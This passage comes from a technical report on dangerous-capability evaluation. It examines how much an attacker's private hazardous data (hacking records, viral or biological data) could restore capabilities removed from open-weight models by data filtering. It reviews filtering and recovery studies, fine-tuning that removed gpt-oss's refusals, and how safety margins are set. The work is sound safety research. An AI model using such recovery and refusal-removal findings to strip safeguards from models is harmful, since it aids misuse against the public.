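To test extrapolation, they fitted the formula to the three smallest models with up to 80,000 pairs and predicted the loss for the other 20 combinations of model and dataset size. The average error was 3.1% and the largest 7.1%, equivalent to errors of about 16% and 39% in the amount of data. Correlations between loss and search quality were about −0.99. This is a good result for a small dataset used repeatedly, but the training and test questions came from the same collection, and the largest dataset was only four times the size of the largest one used in the fit. The fitted floor on the loss was zero, which may reflect the limited range as much as the task.

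The learning rate had little effect on the lowest loss. Results from five rates had an average standard deviation of 0.008, so fine-tuning curves may need less tuning than the small models in Lourie, Cho and colleagues' experiments. Weight decay mattered more, and for one model its best value doubled each time the number of unique pairs halved. By that rule, an evaluator who tuned weight decay on 320,000 exercises and kept the same value for 10,000 real records would set it 32 times too low. The attacker could then get a better result than the evaluator's procedure suggests, even if the exchange rate is correct.

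### Training by trial and reward

In reinforcement learning, a model trains on its own attempts, and a single task can produce thousands of them. An attacker with a program that checks whether an intrusion succeeded might therefore need no recorded solutions. The number of tokens in a private archive would be a poor guide to how much a model could learn from such a setup.

Researchers have also found regular patterns in reinforcement learning, often using compute instead of dataset size. *CoScale-RL* (2026) cites work by Khatri and colleagues showing that reinforcement learning scales differently from pre-training and that part of a reward curve can predict final accuracy. *How RL Reshapes LLM Reasoning* (2026) finds that two formulas closely approximate the increase in reward over a limited range of compute. One formula eventually levels off and the other keeps rising, so their close fit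 within that range does not show whether reward would keep rising beyond it.

The theoretical explanation for these formulas considers a model learning which reasoning strategy to use from a single training problem. It assumes that practice on this problem helps with every test question. An evaluator who trains a model on hacking exercises would have to establish that the same is true for real systems.

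*Training Foundation Models with a Single Algorithm* (2026) reviews the scaling of reinforcement learning and the scaling of transfer as separate lines of research. An exchange rate between proxy tasks and target tasks in this setting would have to specify the amount of compute and the grader.

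## Experiments that trained on both proxy data and the withheld data

Researchers who study data filtering still have the data they remove, whereas an evaluator lacks the target data. These researchers pre-train one model on a full collection and another on the same collection without one domain. They can then fine-tune one copy of the filtered model on permitted data and another on data that includes the withheld domain, and compare the gains. These experiments come closest to testing the conversion from proxy data to target data.

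### A direct comparison in protein models

The most direct comparison is in *The Effectiveness and Durability of Pretraining Data Filtering in Protein Language Models*. The experimenters pre-trained models of 8 million to 3 billion parameters with and without viral proteins. They tested how well each model ranked mutations by their effects, using the average correlation with laboratory rankings as the score (1 would be perfect agreement). They then fine-tuned the largest models on laboratory measurements, either of non-viral proteins alone or of a mixture that included some viral ones. The scores on held-out viral proteins were:

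| Fine-tuning data | Filtered model | Unfiltered model | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.141 | 0.257 | 0.116 |
| Proxy data only | 0.214 | 0.305 | 0.091 |
| Mixture | 0.236 | 0.299 | 0.063 |

Proxy data raised the filtered model's score by 0.073 and the mixture raised it by 0.095, so the proxy gave about 77% of the mixture's gain. An evaluator with only the proxy result would have had to multiply that gain by 1.3 to estimate the mixture's.

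### Which model to compare with

The earlier figure of 63% for proxy data compares the filtered model with an unfiltered one that had received no fine-tuning. But the same fine-tuning also improved the unfiltered model, by 0.048. Compared with an unfiltered model that had the same fine-tuning, the filtered model closed only 22% of the gap:

| Fine-tuning data | Gap closed, only the filtered model fine-tuned | Gap closed, both models fine-tuned |
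|---|---|---|
| Proxy data only | 63% | 22% |
| Mixture | 82% | 46% |

The first comparison is useful to an evaluator who considers the unfiltered model's original score dangerous and wants to know whether permitted data could raise a filtered model to that score. The second better measures how much the filtered model still lacks. Most of the gain from proxy data probably came from learning the ranking task, which helps a model whatever its pre-training data. By the second comparison, the proxy data achieved less than half as much as the mixture.

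Adding the viral measurements to the proxy data did not help the unfiltered model, which scored 0.299 after training on the mixture and 0.305 after training on proxy data alone. The exchange rate between two datasets therefore depends on what the model learned in pre-training, and an evaluator who measured it on an unfiltered model could greatly underestimate how much target data would help a filtered one.

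### The mixture and the attacker's data

Viral proteins made up only about a tenth of the measurements in the mixture, so the mixture's gain is not the gain from target data alone. More viral measurements might have raised the score further. The experimenters also compared only one amount of each kind of data, so there are two data points and no learning curves. The results therefore don't determine τ, even though the experimenters had the withheld data.

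Another of their tests suggests that an attacker could gain considerably more than the mixture provided. They trained a copy of the filtered model further on the withheld protein sequences, without laboratory measurements. Its score rose to 0.282, a gain of 0.141, which is about twice the proxy's 0.073. When they then fine-tuned this copy on the proxy measurements, it scored about as well as the unfiltered model with the same fine-tuning, for a total gain of roughly 0.16. An evaluator would thus have to multiply the proxy gain by 1.3 to 2.2, depending on what data the attacker has.

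The factor also varies with the test. On a second set of viral proteins, unrelated to any in the fine-tuning data, proxy data closed 33% of the gap to the original unfiltered model and the mixture closed 51%. The proxy data gave 65% of the mixture's gain, so the factor was about 1.5.

These ratios are uncertain because the main test used 18 sets of viral measurements and the experimenters pre-trained only one model of each kind at each size. When both models had the same fine-tuning, the difference between the gaps left by the two kinds of data was barely statistically significant (p = 0.045).

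### Larger models lose more from filtering

Filtering clearly lowered the mutation score only in models with 650 million and 3 billion parameters. An evaluator who ran the experiment on a smaller model would have found that target data added little or nothing, and might have concluded that non-viral data was just as good.

Larger models made better use of viral data. Between 8 million and 3 billion parameters, the score on viral proteins rose by 0.196 for models pre-trained with viral proteins and by 0.071 for models pre-trained without them, or 36% as much (95% confidence interval: 13% to 60%). On non-viral proteins, the models pre-trained without viral proteins improved 99% as much as the others.

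In *Modular Pretraining Enables Access Control*, Roland, Cubuktepe and colleagues (2026) found the same widening gap in language models of 50 million to 5 billion parameters. They suggest that a small model improves on any domain mainly by learning general features of language, which other text also teaches. As models and datasets grow, more of the improvement comes from domain-specific knowledge that other text cannot provide. If they are right, an exchange rate measured on a small model will be too high for a large one.

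Longer pre-training can have a similar effect. In the 650-million-parameter protein models, the difference in loss on viral sequences grew from 0.058 to 0.147 nats as pre-training went from 25,000 to 150,000 steps, and it was still growing when training ended.

### Measuring the loss in compute

Researchers often express the effect of filtering as an effective compute slowdown. They find how much compute an unfiltered model would need to reach the filtered model's loss on the withheld domain, then divide the filtered model's compute by that amount. Like effective data transferred, D_T, the slowdown is a horizontal distance between two curves, but the axis is compute.

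Rathi and Radford (2026), in *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering*, used medicine as a harmless stand-in for a dangerous domain because their models were too small to have dangerous capabilities. They trained models of 61 million to 1.8 billion parameters, using more text for larger models. For the largest model, removing whole medical documents caused a slowdown of about 30 times, while removing individual medical words and phrases, including those in unrelated documents, caused one of over 7,000 times. The model trained without those words and phrases scored near chance on two medical exams, but its performance in other subjects fell little, except in biology.

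A compute slowdown is larger than the corresponding difference in data. When model size and data grow in proportion, each grows as the square root of compute, so a 30-fold slowdown corresponds to 5.5 times less data and a model 5.5 times smaller. For a 7,000-fold slowdown, both factors are about 84. The data in this comparison is unfiltered web text, only some of it medical, so the slowdown does not show how much other text would substitute for a given amount of medical text.

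The larger figure, a 7,000-fold slowdown, also seems to depend on extrapolation. If compute is proportional to model size times data, the largest model used about 870 times as much compute as the smallest, so the equivalent unfiltered model would use much less compute than any model in the experiment.

The slowdown can be far smaller when the remaining data closely resembles what the researchers removed. Roland and colleagues trained a small model on children's stories, leaving out some topics. The other stories taught it enough to do as well on one of the missing topics as a model trained on all the topics did after 65% of its training, a slowdown of about 1.5 times.

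### Withheld data that the filter missed

A filter can leave some target data behind, which would make the permitted data look more useful than it is. Roland and colleagues tested this by labeling only half of their training data and having the filter treat all unlabeled text as permitted. On the domains the filter was meant to remove, the resulting model did as well as an unfiltered model that had completed 85% of its training.

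*Beyond Data Filtering* (Shilov, Cloud and colleagues, 2025) measured the effect of unlabeled target data as an equivalent number of ordinary training tokens. The researchers trained a model on English and Spanish stories with a method that steers Spanish into a small group of weights, then deleted those weights. In one run, 144 million Spanish tokens were unlabeled. After the deletion, the model was about as good at Spanish as an ordinary one trained on 965,000 Spanish tokens, so the leakage into the remaining weights was equivalent to about 0.7% of the unlabeled tokens.

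To make this conversion, the researchers first trained ordinary models on the same English text plus known amounts of Spanish. This gave them the target-data curve that an evaluator lacks. The leaked share was smaller in larger models, but the experiments included only models with 8 million to 64 million parameters.

### How close the proxy has to be

Permitted data does not always restore a missing capability. In *Deep Ignorance*, O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) removed text related to biological threats from the pre-training data of 6.9-billion-parameter models. They then fine-tuned the models on ordinary encyclopedia text, using the same procedure as for text from the withheld domain. The encyclopedia text did not raise the models' scores on questions about that domain, so τ was close to zero, at least for the amount of text they used.

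The protein models' proxy data was much closer to the target, because it came from the same type of laboratory measurement and trained the models on the same task. The result also depends on the evaluation metric. When the experimenters withheld only some groups of viral proteins from pre-training, the models got worse at predicting sequences mainly in those groups, and training on the remaining groups did little to compensate. But non-viral measurements produced most of the mixture's gain in ranking mutations.

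Wei, Che and colleagues (2025), in *Best Practices for Biorisk Evaluations on Open-Weight Bio-Foundation Models*, found that the gains from fine-tuning carried over to close relatives of the training data, but only weakly or not at all to more distant ones. An average exchange rate for a whole domain could therefore be much too low for some parts and too high for others.

Shilov and colleagues removed biology from the Wikipedia articles used to pre-train a 254-million-parameter model. In a second version, they also removed medicine, chemistry and environmental science. The first version needed 85 million tokens of biology in fine-tuning to match an unfiltered model on biology, and the second needed 92 million. Including the related subjects in pre-training therefore reduced the biology tokens needed by only about 7 million, or 8%, which is equal to 25 fine-tuning steps out of 350. Related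 data may have a different value when used in fine-tuning.

A model's score can rise after proxy training without the model learning relevant facts. O'Brien and colleagues trained some models on deliberately false biology texts, hoping to make accurate knowledge harder to acquire, but the texts often raised the filtered models' scores. The researchers suspect that the texts made the models familiar enough with the subject to guess answers from superficial clues. Always choosing the longest answer on the original four-choice exam gave a score of 46%, so they used versions of the test designed to reduce such guessing.

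### How much withheld data restores the capability

Filtered models usually need more target data to catch up than models whose developers tried to remove the knowledge after pre-training. In O'Brien and colleagues' experiments, filtering withstood up to 10,000 fine-tuning steps and about 300 million tokens from the withheld domain, more than ten times what the post-training safeguards withstood. The protein study cites the same figures as the maximum needed for recovery. Those 300 million tokens are only about 0.05% of the 550 billion used in pre-training.

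The attacker may not have to fine-tune on every fact. O'Brien and colleagues found that filtered models could answer questions well when the prompt included a passage containing the answer. Someone with a private archive could likewise put parts of it in prompts, and a conversion based only on fine-tuning data would not count that use.

In other experiments, models recovered after much less fine-tuning. In *DETER*, Glarou and Jaggi (2026) also used medicine as a stand-in and trained models with 113 million to 1.03 billion parameters. Their largest model trained on document-filtered data needed only 100,000 tokens of medical research text to match an unfiltered model on similar text. Shilov and colleagues' model was only a quarter of the size but needed 850 times as much biology text.

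The choice of reference model probably explains part of this difference. Glarou and Jaggi's unfiltered model had learned from educational web pages, while the test and fine-tuning data were both medical research. The filtered model could catch up partly by learning how research articles are written, without learning all the medicine it had missed. Shilov and colleagues used Wikipedia for pre-training, fine-tuning and testing, so there was no new style to learn. The protein models similarly closed more of the gap when the reference model received no fine-tuning.

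A low starting score is a poor guide to how much target data a model needs. Glarou and Jaggi compared two further methods at their largest size:

- In suppression, they periodically trained the model to do worse on medical text during pre-training.
- In unlearning, they disrupted its medical knowledge after pre-training.

The unlearned model started out scoring worse on medical questions than the suppressed model, but it needed 150,000 tokens to recover, while the suppressed model needed 2.09 million. An evaluator who saw only the starting scores would have wrongly expected the unlearned model to need more.

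The effective compute slowdown also doesn't predict recovery well. In Rathi and Radford's largest models, removing individual words and phrases gave a slowdown more than 230 times greater than removing whole documents, but the amount of medical text needed for recovery was only about nine times greater.

### Does the share grow with model size?

Researchers disagree about whether larger models need a larger or smaller share of their pre-training data to recover. Rathi and Radford found that the share falls as models grow. *The Effectiveness and Durability of Pretraining Data Filtering in Protein Language Models* reports that it rises, and notes the conflict. Glarou and Jaggi's results allow the same calculation, assuming 20 pre-training tokens per parameter:

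| Experiment | Tokens to recover, smallest model | Tokens to recover, largest model | Share of pre-training data |
|---|---|---|---|
| Medicine, document filtering | 130,000 | 100,000 | Falls from 0.006% to 0.0005% |
| Medicine, filtering and suppression | 390,000 | 2.09 million | Falls from 0.017% to 0.010% |
| Viral protein sequences, filtering | Under 140 million | About 0.9 to 1.4 billion | Rises from under 0.05% to 0.3–0.4% |

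Much of the disagreement comes from the share's denominator, the amount of training data. In the medicine experiments, larger models trained on proportionally more text, so the share could fall even when the number of tokens in its numerator rose, as happened with suppression. The protein models all trained on about 315 billion tokens, so their share could only move in the same direction as the numerator.

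For example, suppose the number of tokens needed for recovery grows as the square root of model size. A model 100 times as large then needs ten times as many tokens. Its recovery tokens, as a share of its pre-training data, are ten times higher if both models had the same amount of pre-training data, but only one-tenth as high if the larger model had 100 times as much.

The denominator does not fully explain the trend, because the number of tokens needed for recovery fell slightly for medicine with document filtering and rose for proteins. The protein models also differed in more than size, since the smallest had about 39,000 pre-training tokens per parameter and the largest about 100. The trend is less certain among the largest protein models. Recovery in predicting viral sequences took 4.1 to 4.6 exaFLOPs (billions of billions of calculations) with 650 million parameters and 14 to 24 with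 3 billion. But each token takes about four times as much compute in the larger model, so both could have needed the same number of tokens. The number probably did rise on the mutation test.

Roland and colleagues' results could support either side. They gave filtered models of every size the same recovery sample of about half a million tokens, and larger models regained less of the missing capability. But the models were pre-trained on 20 tokens per parameter, so the sample is 0.05% of the pre-training data for a 50-million-parameter model and 0.0005% for a 5-billion-parameter model. Roland and colleagues acknowledge that this shrinking share is an expected cause of the trend, and they did not measure how many tokens full recovery would take.

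### Extrapolating from small models

An evaluator who assumed that every model needs the same share of its pre-training data to recover would have overestimated the tokens needed by Glarou and Jaggi's largest filtered model by a factor of 12. Their smallest filtered model recovered after training on 0.006% of its pre-training data. At that share, the largest would have needed 1.2 million tokens, but it needed only 100,000. An error in this direction could lead a developer to think that an attacker's archive was too small to matter.

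Assuming a constant number of tokens would have given a better estimate there, 130,000. For proteins, the same assumption would have given too low an estimate, because recovery took two to four times as many tokens in the 650-million-parameter model as in the 150-million-parameter model. Underestimating the tokens needed is a cautious error, because it overstates what a given amount of target data could do.

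The choice between the two rules matters more over longer extrapolations. If a released model has 1,000 times as many parameters as the test model and proportionally more pre-training data, the two predictions differ by a factor of 1,000. An attacker's archive has a fixed size, so an evaluator should predict the number of tokens directly, using models of several sizes that each have about as much pre-training data per parameter as the model to be released.

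Recovery is also only one point on the target-data curve, the amount of data at which a filtered model matches an unfiltered one. An attacker may have more data than that, or may need less to cause harm. To estimate the gain from a different amount, an evaluator would need the rest of the curve.

### Few pairs of domains

Only two of these comparisons fine-tuned some copies of a filtered model on permitted data alone and others on data from the withheld domain, then tested them all on that domain. One used non-viral proteins as the permitted data and a mixture that included viral proteins as the withheld-domain data, at a single model size. The other used encyclopedia text as the permitted data and biology as the withheld domain, but encyclopedia text is too different from biology to represent a carefully chosen proxy.

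The remaining experiments changed the pre-training data or measured how much performance a model recovered by training on the withheld data. Most concern biology or medicine. Roland and colleagues also included cybersecurity, nuclear physics and a programming language, but they did not fine-tune on a proxy for each domain and compare the gain with the gain from the domain's own data. None of these studies compared training on hacking exercises with training on records of real software flaws.

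## How evaluators handle the missing data in practice

Without an exchange rate, evaluators allow for the data they lack in other ways. Some leave a margin below the score they consider dangerous, and others compare the model with ones that people can already use. One developer has trained a model with and without hacking data and published the difference.

### Where fine-tuning enters a safety case

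Goemans and colleagues break the claim that a model poses no unacceptable cyber risk into narrower claims that evidence can support directly. In their example, the danger is that the model could help someone without technical training attack critical infrastructure with the skill of a cybersecurity apprentice. The developer tests for this with capture-the-flag challenges, exercises in which the solver breaks into a system to retrieve a hidden piece of text. A low enough score is evidence that the model can't provide such help.

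Fine-tuning supports one of the narrowest claims, that the evaluator has brought out everything the model can do. If the attackers are sophisticated, the evaluator should refine the prompts, tools and fine-tuning over several rounds, ideally stopping only when no known method would predictably bring a large improvement. The fine-tuning results then become part of the safety case.

The template also lists objections that could defeat each piece of evidence. One is that a state may have private data, and the proposed answer is "sufficiently conservative capability thresholds". Goemans and colleagues give the same answer to another objection, that attackers may keep improvements in tools and prompting secret. The safety margin in the thresholds therefore has to cover both, but the template includes no method for calculating how large it should be.

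The thresholds are based on human performance. Evaluators would have non-experts and apprentices attempt the same challenges with only internet search. If apprentices solved 45%, a developer might set the threshold at 40% to allow for later improvement. But evaluators can't tell from human results whether a five-point margin is enough.

Goemans and colleagues warn that commercial pressure could lead evaluators to choose tasks that the model does badly on. The same pressure could affect the choice of margin if there is no agreed way to calculate it. Goemans and colleagues also mention testing how well people can forecast evaluation results under new conditions. An evaluator who had correctly forecast the effect of fine-tuning on several permitted datasets would have a better basis for choosing a margin.

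### Official guidance and company policy

Developers who sign the European Union's voluntary *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (safety chapter by Samwald, Bengio and colleagues, 2025) commit to specifying which risks they will accept. According to the Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Elicitation for Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (2025), they must also test models with methods, such as fine-tuning, that match the abilities of likely misusers. An evaluator can match an attacker's computing power and expertise by spending more, but can't match a private archive that way.

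An earlier version of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* let the company release a model under its existing safeguards if the model's capabilities were "sufficiently far away" from the danger thresholds. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) says the company can't yet specify in much detail which evaluations will show that a model has crossed a threshold, and recommends that developers make a strong argument for safety instead. For models that could help design new biological or chemical weapons, the argument should cover attackers who steal the weights and modify them. So even a developer that never publishes its weights would need some idea of what a thief's own data could add to the model.

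### What stood in for dangerous data

Wallace and colleagues tried to find the worst an attacker could do with gpt-oss. They assumed the attacker had technical expertise, millions of dollars' worth of computing time and the ability to collect relevant data, but couldn't build such a model from scratch. They fine-tuned gpt-oss mainly with reinforcement learning, using the same system OpenAI uses to train its own reasoning models.

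In biology, the permitted data came from several places:

- public question sets on biology, chemistry and laboratory methods
- OpenAI's internal datasets, including one on practical laboratory knowledge that experts rarely write down
- laboratory protocols from the internet into which o3, another OpenAI model, had inserted errors for gpt-oss to find

They made the last set because the model was furthest behind human experts at finding errors in protocols. It was still behind them after the training.

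Scores on many biology tests rose substantially, but most of the improvement came from ending refusals and training the model to use a web browser. On one set of questions about biological threats, the released model scored zero because it refused to answer, while the fine-tuned model surpassed the experts. An evaluator who scaled up this whole gain to allow for better data would overstate the data's effect, because an attacker can remove the refusals only once. A better baseline is a version that no longer refuses but has had no biology training. Wallace and colleagues made such a version and reported its scores.

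For cybersecurity, the evaluators trained the model on 264 capture-the-flag challenges from high school, college and uncategorized sets, and tested it on professional ones. Its score rose by less than the margin of error. On five simulated computer networks, every model scored zero unless it received hints. Other methods, such as imitating a stronger model's successful solutions, added at most four percentage points.

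The gpt-oss model had never refused the hacking tests, so there were no refusals to remove, and web browsing rarely helped. Most failures came from general weaknesses, such as managing time badly, misusing tools and giving up too soon. This gives some reason to think that real records of software flaws wouldn't have helped the model much either. A more capable model might make fewer of these mistakes and benefit more from specialized data.

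Wallace and colleagues acknowledged that their training data was relatively small and didn't cover all the necessary skills. They also thought adding back the hazardous documents they had filtered out of pre-training might improve the model beyond what reinforcement learning had achieved.

Wallace and colleagues had some indirect evidence about pre-training data from o4-mini, another OpenAI model, which was pre-trained on about twice as much biology data as gpt-oss. The two models did about equally well on general tests and on biology tests. Wallace and colleagues suggested that attackers might therefore not gain much quickly from further pre-training on biology. But halving the data may raise loss by only a few percent, which might not show in test scores. Halving the amount of ordinary biology text also differs from removing the most hazardous documents.

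### Comparing models instead of extrapolating

Wallace and colleagues compared the fine-tuned gpt-oss with o3 instead of estimating what better data would add. OpenAI had already judged o3 to be below "High" capability, the level at which a model could give novices meaningful help in creating known biological threats. The fine-tuned gpt-oss beat o3 by one point on one in-house biology test, scored lower on the others and didn't surpass it on any hacking test. In separate biology tests with the nonprofit SecureBio, the two models performed about equally. These results contributed to OpenAI's decision to publish the gpt-oss weights.

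The comparison doesn't show how much more improvement would have been safe. "High" is defined by what people could do with a model, not by a test score, so the distance between o3 and that level is unknown. It may have been small in biology, where OpenAI treated its next major release, ChatGPT Agent, as High.

Comparing one open-weight model with another can reduce the problem of missing data. If an attacker's archive would improve gpt-oss and an existing open-weight model equally, then using gpt-oss instead gives the attacker only the difference that already exists between the two models, however large that improvement is. But the two models may not benefit equally. In the protein experiments, adding viral measurements to the fine-tuning data helped the filtered model but not the unfiltered one.

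Wallace and colleagues didn't fine-tune the competing models, so they probably underestimated what attackers could already do. They also warned that a series of releases could eventually reach a dangerous level even if each was only slightly more capable than the last.

Government testers make similar comparisons. The US agency CAISI and Britain's AI Security Institute assessed Kimi K3, an open-weight model from the Chinese company Moonshot AI, by having models attack a simulated corporate network. K3 completed 17 of the 32 steps on average, while the most capable American models completed 28.5. But an attacker can fine-tune K3 on private data much more easily than a model that stays on its developer's servers. In the worked example, an open model scores 38 after proxy training and a closed model scores 45, but with an exchange rate τ of 0.01, the attacker's data would raise the open model's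 score above the closed model's.

### An extrapolation over attempts

Wallace and colleagues did extrapolate one curve, for the number of times a model tries each challenge. They used the formula

share solved = 100 × [1 − (1 − p)^(k^α)]

where k is the number of attempts, p is the success rate on one attempt and α measures how independent the attempts are. If α is 1, each attempt is a fresh chance. If it is lower, a model that fails once tends to fail again in the same way. The fitted curve reached 75% on professional challenges after 367 attempts.

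Suppose, for illustration, that a single attempt succeeds 20% of the time. Seven independent attempts would raise the chance of at least one success above 75%, so needing 367 implies that α is only about 0.31. Wallace and colleagues thought that hundreds of attempts might be feasible for someone searching a copy of open-source code for flaws, but would probably deter an attacker trying to stay unnoticed on a live system.

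The estimate applies to the model as already trained, and further training on better data would change the estimate. If target data raised the success rate on one attempt from 20% to 30% and left α the same, about 80 attempts would be enough instead of 367. Even a modest gain from the missing data could therefore make an attack much more practical.

### Removing data to see what it was worth

Like researchers who study filtering, Moonshot measured the value of some data by leaving it out of a model, in this case K3.1 Pro, the successor to K3 (Maier, 2026, *Kimi K3.1 Pro*). The company noticed the model's hacking ability rising during training and traced the improvement to security material in the general training data and security tasks in reinforcement learning. It removed both from the version it planned to publish but kept the general coding tasks.

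Moonshot then tested both versions on recently disclosed flaws in software such as the Linux kernel. Each version received the source code, a short hint and the compiled program, and had three attempts to make the program run code of the model's choosing. The version trained with the security data solved 90.5% of the tasks, compared with 81% for the released version and 33.3% for the original K3, according to Constantin (2026), in *Moonshot releases Kimi K3.1 Pro and says it cut its hacking skills*.

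The 9.5-point difference understates the effect in one respect, because the version with security data was already close to the maximum score and had little room to show an advantage. Removing the data doubled the share of unsolved tasks, from 9.5% to 19%.

Several other things make the result hard to interpret as the value of target data:

- Moonshot AI's *Kimi K3.1 Pro Tech Blog* describes the model as K3 with much more training added. The removal affected only this later training, so the released version kept whatever K3 had already learned about security.
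- Moonshot removed written material and practice tasks together, and the result doesn't show how much each contributed.
- The comparison was with a "similar version" of the model, as Baptista (2026), in *Moonshot curbs hacking ability in new Kimi model*, reports, and the two may have differed in other ways.
- General coding tasks can also teach a model about flaws, because finding and fixing errors is part of ordinary programming.

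The result also comes from removing data during development, but an attacker would add it to a finished model. Moonshot could measure the gain from adding it by fine-tuning two copies of the released model, as in the protein experiments. That test would still leave out an attacker's private records, which were never in Moonshot's data.

The result is still useful for judging the release. Moonshot wanted to avoid publishing weights that would "extend the absolute frontier of cyber capability". By Moonshot's own count, DeepSeek's open model V4.1-Flash scored 85.7% on the same test, 4.7 points above the released K3.1 Pro. The removed data had been worth about twice that gap. Restoring half of the lost performance would therefore give an attacker a model about as good as DeepSeek's, and restoring all of it would give them a better one.

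### Turning measured ratios into a margin

An evaluator could base a margin on experiments that measured the gain from both proxy and target data. Let R be the proxy gain as a share of the target gain. If a model scores S_0 before fine-tuning and gains G points from proxy data, the attacker's estimated score is

S_0 + G/R

and the margin to add to the evaluator's result is G/R − G.

In the worked example, the model starts at 20 and gains 18 points, and a score of 45 would make it too dangerous to release. There are three values of R for viral proteins, including the 77% from the main comparison. A rough fourth value comes from K3.1 Pro, which improved on K3 by 47.7 points without the security data and by 57.2 points with it, a ratio of 83%. This value is weaker evidence because both versions of K3.1 Pro had far more training than K3 in many other subjects.

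| Comparison | R | Margin | Attacker's estimated score |
|---|---|---|---|
| K3.1 Pro without and with security data | 83% | 4 points | 42 |
| Viral proteins, main test | 77% | 5 points | 43 |
| Viral proteins unrelated to the fine-tuning data | 65% | 10 points | 48 |
| Viral proteins, with further training on the withheld sequences | 46% | 21 points | 59 |

The model passes with the first two ratios and fails with the others. It is safe to release only if R is above 72% (18 divided by 25), so the measured range doesn't settle the decision. The developer has to show that R is above this threshold, which is a more specific requirement than "sufficiently conservative".

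R also depends on the amount of data, even if the exchange rate is constant. In the worked example with τ at 0.1, fine-tuning on 100,000 tokens of proxy data adds 6 points and the same amount of target data adds 12, so R is 50%. With 10 million tokens of each, the gains are 18 and 24, and R is 75%. An evaluator who used the higher ratio for a small dataset would leave too small a margin. R would also be too high if it were calculated from equal amounts of data but the attacker had more data than the evaluator.

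### When the margin is too wide or too narrow

If R is low enough, no model can pass. With a starting score of 20 and a threshold of 45, a model can pass only if its proxy gain is at most 25 × R points, which is 2.5 points when R is 10%. On a test with 1,000 problems, chance could hide a gain that large. Even if the two measured scores were identical, the 95% confidence interval for the gain would extend to about 3.5 points, treating the two results as independent. The evaluator would therefore have to reject every model that started at 20, including those that had learned nothing.

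The margin becomes useless in this way when R falls below about 14%. With only 200 problems, the limit is about 31%. A longer test lets the evaluator use a worse proxy, but it doesn't measure R.

The opposite error occurs if the evaluator ignores sampling error. The margin is the measured gain divided by the ratio R, so a measured gain of zero gives a margin of zero whatever R is. But the proxy data may have been a poor substitute, as encyclopedia text was for biology in the experiments by O'Brien and colleagues. R was close to zero in those experiments, so no fixed multiple of the proxy gain would have covered what target data could add.

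The hacking results for gpt-oss raise this problem. Suppose a model's score on 200 problems rises from 30% to 32% after training on exercises. The confidence interval for the gain extends to about 11 points. Dividing that by an R of 46% means the attacker's gain could be as much as 24 points. The evaluator could narrow the interval with a longer test, but would need to calibrate on publicly disclosed flaws to judge whether exercises are a reasonable substitute for the missing data.
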